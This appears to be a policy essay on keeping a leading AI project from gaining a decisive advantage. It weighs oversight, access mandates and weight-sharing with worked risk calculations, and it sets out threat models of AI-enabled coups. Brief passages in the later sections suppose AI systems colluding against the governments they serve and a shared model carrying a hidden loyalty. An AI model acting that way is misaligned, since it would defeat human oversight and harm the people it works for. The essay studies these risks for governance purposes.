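### Why speed matters most

Suppose a government sues company A, from the earlier example, when its lead reaches 10 index points, and wins after three years, faster than in either the Microsoft or the Google case. The lead would reach its full 37.5 points about two and a half months into the case, so the ruling would come more than 33 months too late to stop it growing.

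Winning in court doesn't end the delay. The Google judgment took effect 60 days after Mehta issued it. Once the government chooses the privacy safeguards for user data, Google has up to six months to build them. Even without appeals or disputes over the details, these two periods could last longer than A's three-month head start.

Appeals can take much longer. The European Commission fined Google €1.49 billion in 2019 for advertising contracts dating back to 2006, and a court annulled the fine in 2024. Digiday's *Google’s antitrust troubles aren’t over* reports that in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended reconsidering the case.

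Regulators can issue temporary orders sooner. In 2019 the European Commission took less than four months from opening a case to order the chip maker Broadcom to suspend some of its contract terms. The Commission had not used this power for 18 years, and even four months would be too long to wait with a leading AI project. Sytsma finds that early intervention works best against an intelligence explosion, which is another reason not to leave the decision to a lawsuit.

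A law would avoid most of this delay if it set the triggers, recipients and starting price before a dangerous lead appeared, and kept the duty in force during any appeal. If the leader won its appeal against an access order, the court could restore its control over sales and award it damages. But the court could not undo a transfer of weights, and Google made a similar argument about its own data. Rivals could therefore use the weights on secured hardware while an appeal is pending, although current hardware offers limited protection.

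Wasil and colleagues recommend emergency drills and a clear division of responsibilities between agencies. A drill could start with a simulated alert that the leader's research has sped up tenfold, then measure how long officials take to give rivals access.

Companies are also more likely to accept these duties before anyone knows who will lead. Suppose each of four companies has a 25% chance of becoming dominant. Without a duty to share, the winner gains 100 and each of the others loses 10. With the duty, the winner gains 40 and each of the others gains 15. Each company would expect to gain 21.25 with the duty and 17.5 without it, so all four should support it. A company that came to believe it had a 90% chance of becoming dominant would expect to gain 37.5 with the duty and 89 without it, and would oppose it.

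With these numbers, a company opposes the duty if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 29%. Four companies that each rate themselves slightly better than average might all refuse, even though they would be better off agreeing. The sharing terms could be more generous to the winner, but that would leave it with a larger advantage.

The companies might also sign contracts among themselves to share their weights if one of them gets far ahead, but competition law could be an obstacle. According to Legal 500's update, a lawsuit filed in 2026 already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for some government-approved voluntary agreements, but a new statute could protect a sharing agreement more clearly.

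Amodei said in November that America's leading AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". While that remains true, none of them can be confident of winning, and lawmakers don't yet depend on a single company. Both could change within weeks of one company automating its research.

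## Estimating how much risk the three safeguards would remove

No AI project has ever had a decisive advantage, so nobody can estimate the risk from past cases. A regulator can still work out which safeguards matter most and what would make them fail.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson proposed the three safeguards in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They think the safeguards could reduce the risk of a decisive advantage to "very low levels" if governments implement them well, though the leader would still be "hugely powerful". They don't show a calculation for this estimate, and they call the essay a rough research note.

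The claim is weaker than it sounds, because Davidson tends to define a decisive advantage as controlling more than 99% of economic output indefinitely. A leader with 80% would not have a decisive advantage by this definition, though it might be able to dominate everyone else in Bostrom's sense.

The proposed version of weight-sharing is also fairly mild. The leader would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model. If spending on training triples every year and the cost of training a model to a given ability halves every eight months, effective computation grows about 8.5-fold a year. A tenfold gap therefore equals about 13 months of progress at the ordinary pace, or 16 index points. That is less than half the 37.5-point gap in the example of companies A and B, but well above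 the 10 points suggested earlier as a trigger for action.

### A procedure for judging the package

A regulator can start by listing the routes to a decisive advantage and noting how each safeguard affects them. It should then ask what the leader still has, how likely the safeguards are to fail together, and what new dangers they create. The table covers the first two steps.

| Route | Oversight | Access mandate | Weight-sharing | What the leader still holds |
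|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small group seizes a state | Exposes secret use of the best models | Gives defenders the same model | Gives rivals a model that the plotters can't switch off | Allies in government, any weapons it has built |
| The leader outgrows everyone else | Gives early evidence | Leaves most of the gains with customers, if the price is low | Adds competing suppliers | More chips and investors' money |
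| A lead of months becomes a large gap in capability | Measures the gap but doesn't shrink it | Lets rivals speed up their research too | Does the same for rivals with enough chips | The next model and better staff |
| The leader hoards innovations during gradual progress | Finds hidden models | Spreads their use but not the methods | Reveals some of the methods | Unpublished research |

Each route needs its own estimate. If coups account for half of a 20% risk and an access mandate does nothing to prevent them, the mandate would have to eliminate the risk from every other route to halve the total risk.

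The last column shows how the leader could remain very powerful. Suppose it owns 60% of the world's AI chips. If everyone has equally good models, the leader can run 1.5 times as many copies as all the others together. If each of its copies also did three times as much useful work, its advantage would be 4.5 to 1. The access mandate and weight-sharing are meant to reduce the difference in quality, but the leader would keep its chips.

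At one and a half to one, the others could plausibly defend themselves if they acted together. A rival with 15% of the chips facing the leader alone would be outnumbered four to one. The leader could also buy more chips until it outnumbered everyone else combined four to one, which would take 80% of the world's supply. Regulators should therefore keep watching the leader's share of chips even when rivals have its best model.

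The leading project's better staff probably matter less as AI does more of the research, although they still know which methods have already failed. Its next model matters more, because the project can keep the model to itself until the law requires sharing.

### Combining the three safeguards

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the risk of a decisive advantage is 20% without safeguards, and each safeguard halves it. If they work independently, the risk falls to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%.

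Now suppose there is a 40% chance that a single event, such as a president taking control of the regulator and the courts, disables all three safeguards. If that happens, the risk returns to 20%; otherwise it stays at 2.5%. The overall risk is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2.5%, or 9.5%.

More generally, if R is the risk without safeguards, c the chance of a shared failure, and f the fraction of the risk that remains when the safeguards work:

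residual risk = R × [c + (1 − c) × f]

The table keeps R at 20%.

| Chance of a shared failure | Each safeguard halves the risk | Each removes three-quarters | All three work perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2% |
| 20% | 6% | 4.3% | 4% |
| 40% | 9.5% | 8.2% | 8% |

A government that made all three safeguards perfect would reduce the risk from 9.5% to 8%. If it instead halved the chance of a shared failure and left the safeguards as they were, the risk would fall to 6%. Ordinary weaknesses in the safeguards contribute more to the total risk than a shared failure does only if the chance of a shared failure is below about 11%.

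A 40% chance is plausible because the safeguards would have to last for years. If the chance of a government abandoning or losing control of them were 5% a year, it would reach about 40% over ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

A modest extra safeguard can therefore remove a lot of risk if it doesn't fail when the others do. Suppose inspectors from an allied country could halve the risk even after a president had captured everyone at home. The total risk would fall from 9.5% to 4.75%, a larger reduction than perfecting the three existing safeguards would achieve.

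In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) make the same argument about techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together. After comparing seven techniques, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many share the same weaknesses.

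### What could disable all three

Engineers have learned from accidents to look for shared causes of failure. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb with four safety mechanisms that fell from an aircraft as it broke up. This one accident defeated three of the mechanisms, because the fall disengaged one and the break-up made two others useless.

Political capture could undermine all three safeguards on a leading AI project. A captured regulator can withdraw the inspectors, approve a high price for access and cite security problems to refuse every company that asks for weights.

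Rapid AI progress could also make all three safeguards fail together. Dung and Mai include abrupt jumps in capability among the conditions that could defeat several techniques at once. During an intelligence explosion, inspectors could fall behind on their reading while the access mandate was stuck in court and weight transfers were waiting for security checks. Dung and Mai also list people's unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. A government worried about a foreign competitor might drop all three safeguards for that reason.

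The safeguards can also depend on each other. Suppose inspectors detect half of all attempts to gain a decisive advantage, and the other two duties begin only when inspectors report a dangerous lead. An attempt they miss would then trigger neither duty, so the risk in the example would be 10% instead of 2.5%, even without political capture. Lawmakers could reduce this dependence by letting public test scores trigger the duties as well.

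Finally, weight-sharing could create a shared weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines AI models that write, defend and test software, reports that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. If the inspectors, the army and several rivals all ran copies of the leader's model, they would have the same blind spots and any secret loyalty it contained. Recipients should therefore keep training at least one independent model, even if it is somewhat weaker, and inspectors should use it too.

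### Four cases

How much the package helps depends on the speed of progress and on who leads. The inputs in the next table are again invented, including the assumption that each safeguard that applies halves the risk.

| Case | Risk without safeguards | Chance of a shared failure | Safeguards that apply | Risk with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress, company in front | 5% | 20% | Three | 1.5% |
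| Rapid progress, company in front | 30% | 40% | Three | 14% |
| State-run project | 30% | 70% | Two | 23% |
| Leader outside the regulator's reach | 20% | – | None | 20% |

If progress is gradual and a company leads, rivals, customers, courts and the government could all resist it. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) described the best models as basically commodities. A government in a dispute with one company could easily switch to another. The safeguards would mostly protect against the market becoming less competitive.

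The essay argues that the American government should take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. A financial crash could therefore turn private projects into a state-run one without any breakthrough in AI.

**Rapid progress with a company in front.** In her Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra fears that people facing such a leader might have to rely on Claude to protect themselves from Claude. Rivals with large data centres could still resist if they already had the leader's model, and so could a government they supplied. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes a form of access mandate for such rivals, requiring companies to serve their internal models to each other's researchers.

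This resistance depends on the duties being in force before research speeds up. Otherwise the chance of failure would be close to 100% and the risk would stay near 30%. Even with the duties in place, a leader could be much harder to resist once it had built its own weapons or robot factories, because equal access to a model doesn't give others equal access to those.

If the state runs the project, only legislators, courts, regional governments and officials willing to disobey could resist at home. Their chances are worse if the government has merged all of the country's AI projects, because no domestic rival is left to receive the weights. Companies could still sell access to the project's models, as in Davidson's Pre-Training Project, but a president who controlled the project could end this.

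Other countries might intervene. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects states to disable any rival project that threatens to give one country a monopoly on the strongest AI, which it calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Intervention could prevent world domination, but it would do little for people whose dictator used weaker AI against them. It is also dangerous, since the paper expects extreme escalation if the United States starts a crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

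**A leader outside the regulator's reach.** Besides restricting the leader's supply of chips, a country can strengthen its own followers by having them share models with each other. Countries with nuclear weapons can also use them to resist the leader, though scholars dispute how reliable this would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could find hidden submarines and missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence made them. Other scholars expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

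An agreement between countries would give resistance a firmer basis. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo proposes a verified deal between the United States and China. It would ban rapid intelligence explosions, require developers to publish their training methods, and let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability. Developers would then reach superintelligence around 2040 instead of within a few years.

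*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* suggests a narrower deal in which Chinese and American companies serve each other their internal models. It predicts that China would agree because the arrangement helps whoever is behind, and argues that verification would be relatively easy because each side need only check that the other serves the same models its own researchers use. But a country would also have to know that its rival wasn't hiding a better model, which requires much of the inspection that the proposal is meant to avoid.

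### Whether the other holders would resist

The case for the three safeguards depends on other people noticing a seizure of power and having the means to stop it. Rival companies are well placed to notice. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that researchers at competing companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to expose a company's misconduct. With nearly equal AI, rival companies could also help a government repair its computer systems, trace an attack and keep essential services running without the leading project's help.

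But the holders might join the leader instead. A company could stay silent in return for a share of the profits or a protected place in the market. If the leader needs help from four other organisations, and each has a 30% chance of exposing the plan when approached, the plan would stay secret 24% of the time (0.7⁴). With one partner, it would stay secret 70% of the time.

Advanced AI could reduce the number of partners a coup requires. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* argues that models like Anthropic's Mythos make it easier for a small group to attack important computer systems, and that some kinds of coup become more plausible as the necessary coalition shrinks. It points to Project Glasswing, which gave early access to companies that run some of the most valuable digital infrastructure, such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Nothing suggests that these companies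 intend to misuse that access, but companies in their position would be among the most useful accomplices in a coup as well as among the best defenders against one.

A regulator can make collusion harder by choosing holders whose interests conflict. Three companies with the same cloud provider are more likely to collude than a public agency answering to opposition legislators, a company with foreign shareholders and a rival with its own best-selling model. The regulator should also prohibit private agreements between holders about how they use the shared model. Even without open collusion, holders that profit from the arrangement have a reason to lobby together against admitting anyone else.

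The AI systems might also collude. Cotra warns that systems running the American and Chinese militaries could cooperate against both governments if their training had gone badly wrong, even if they had different goals. Copies of a single model might collude more easily, which is another reason for holders to keep independent models.

### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson proposed the three safeguards while considering whether Western countries should merge their AI projects or shut down all but the leading one. Some people consider this consolidation inevitable because the leader might gain a decisive advantage anyway. Hadshar and Davidson disagreed, and offered the safeguards as ways to prevent that advantage. Their comparison covers three subjects.

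| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | No race between Western companies, but an uncertain effect on the race with China | More pressure to hurry, though companies may also compete on safety |
| Concentration of power | Much greater, with closer ties to the government | Rivals can expose misconduct and compete to sell better models |
| Security | Fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them | More targets, though the government could help secure them all |

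Pooling every company's chips might speed up American progress and lengthen the country's lead over China, which the United States could use to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the model. A single project would also be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they stress how uncertain this is. They expect how well either arrangement is run to matter more than the number of projects. They also note that both arrangements depend on the American government doing its job well, so a government too weak or corrupt to regulate several companies would probably also manage a single project badly.

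A single project could include checks, such as letting many companies sell its models. But Hadshar and Davidson consider these less reliable than competition, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival" and so easier to reverse. A company with strong rivals loses customers if it withholds its best model, whereas a single project may only have to persuade the officials who made the rule to let it stop selling.

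This is a good argument, but it also counts against their own safeguards. An access mandate and a duty to share weights are policies too, and a leader strong enough to need them may be strong enough to get them repealed. The difference is that the safeguards can keep real competitors in business. If those competitors have their own chips, staff and models, they will outlast a repeal, at least for a while. Competition isn't permanent either, since the leader could buy or outrun its rivals.

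### Critics who fear racing and spread more

One critic who replied to the essay compared each AI project to a draw from an urn containing safe and unsafe AIs. If a single unsafe AI could cause a catastrophe that the safe ones couldn't prevent, fewer projects would be better. With a 5% risk per project, five independent projects would have a 23% chance of producing at least one unsafe AI (1 − 0.95⁵).

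A co-author of the essay replied that a single good project might save the rest by finding a way to make AI safe and sharing it, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training methods are dangerous. The critic doubted that companies would give competitors such valuable knowledge. The co-author conceded that one bad project could outweigh a good one once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

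The critic made a similar point about theft. If a thief had a 50% chance of breaking into one central project but a 33% chance with each of three separate ones, the thief would have a 70% chance of breaking into at least one of the three. Another reader thought the essay had missed the main advantage of a merger, which was that it would probably slow progress a great deal.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works to prevent AI from causing human extinction, would go much further. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is for countries to halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe uses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) objects that a country can't rely on advanced AI for a decisive advantage if the AI has goals of its own. On this view, rules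 that spread power among several developers address the wrong danger if all of them are building AI that nobody can control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, and that countries including China could avoid one by cooperating.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* argues that a company gains less by automating its research first if competitors can use its best research model. Companies would then have less reason to race towards automation and might invest in other things, such as better data. But the paper also acknowledges that access would probably speed up overall progress in the short term by bringing trailing companies back into the race, and that the American government currently lacks the technical capacity to check compliance.

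A regulator should therefore weigh the reduction in one risk against any increase in the others. In the invented example, the package cuts the risk of a decisive advantage from 20% to 9.5%. If it increased the risk of an equally bad disaster by more than 10.5 percentage points, it would do more harm than good. Hadshar and Davidson did not model this trade-off. They put the risk from AI that escapes human control below 10%, and acknowledged that this was lower than many people's estimates.

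The same test applies to each safeguard. Oversight adds little danger, while weight-sharing adds the most, through theft and racing. In the example, weight-sharing lowers the risk only from 11% to 9.5%, so on these numbers it would be worth having only if it added less than 1.5 percentage points to other risks.

However, that calculation assumes that political capture would disable weight-sharing along with the other safeguards. If rivals had already received readable copies, a captured government couldn't be sure of taking them back. If those copies still halved the risk after capture, the total risk would be 5.5%, and weight-sharing would remove 5.5 percentage points instead of 1.5. Copies on secured hardware would lose this benefit if the government controlled the keys.
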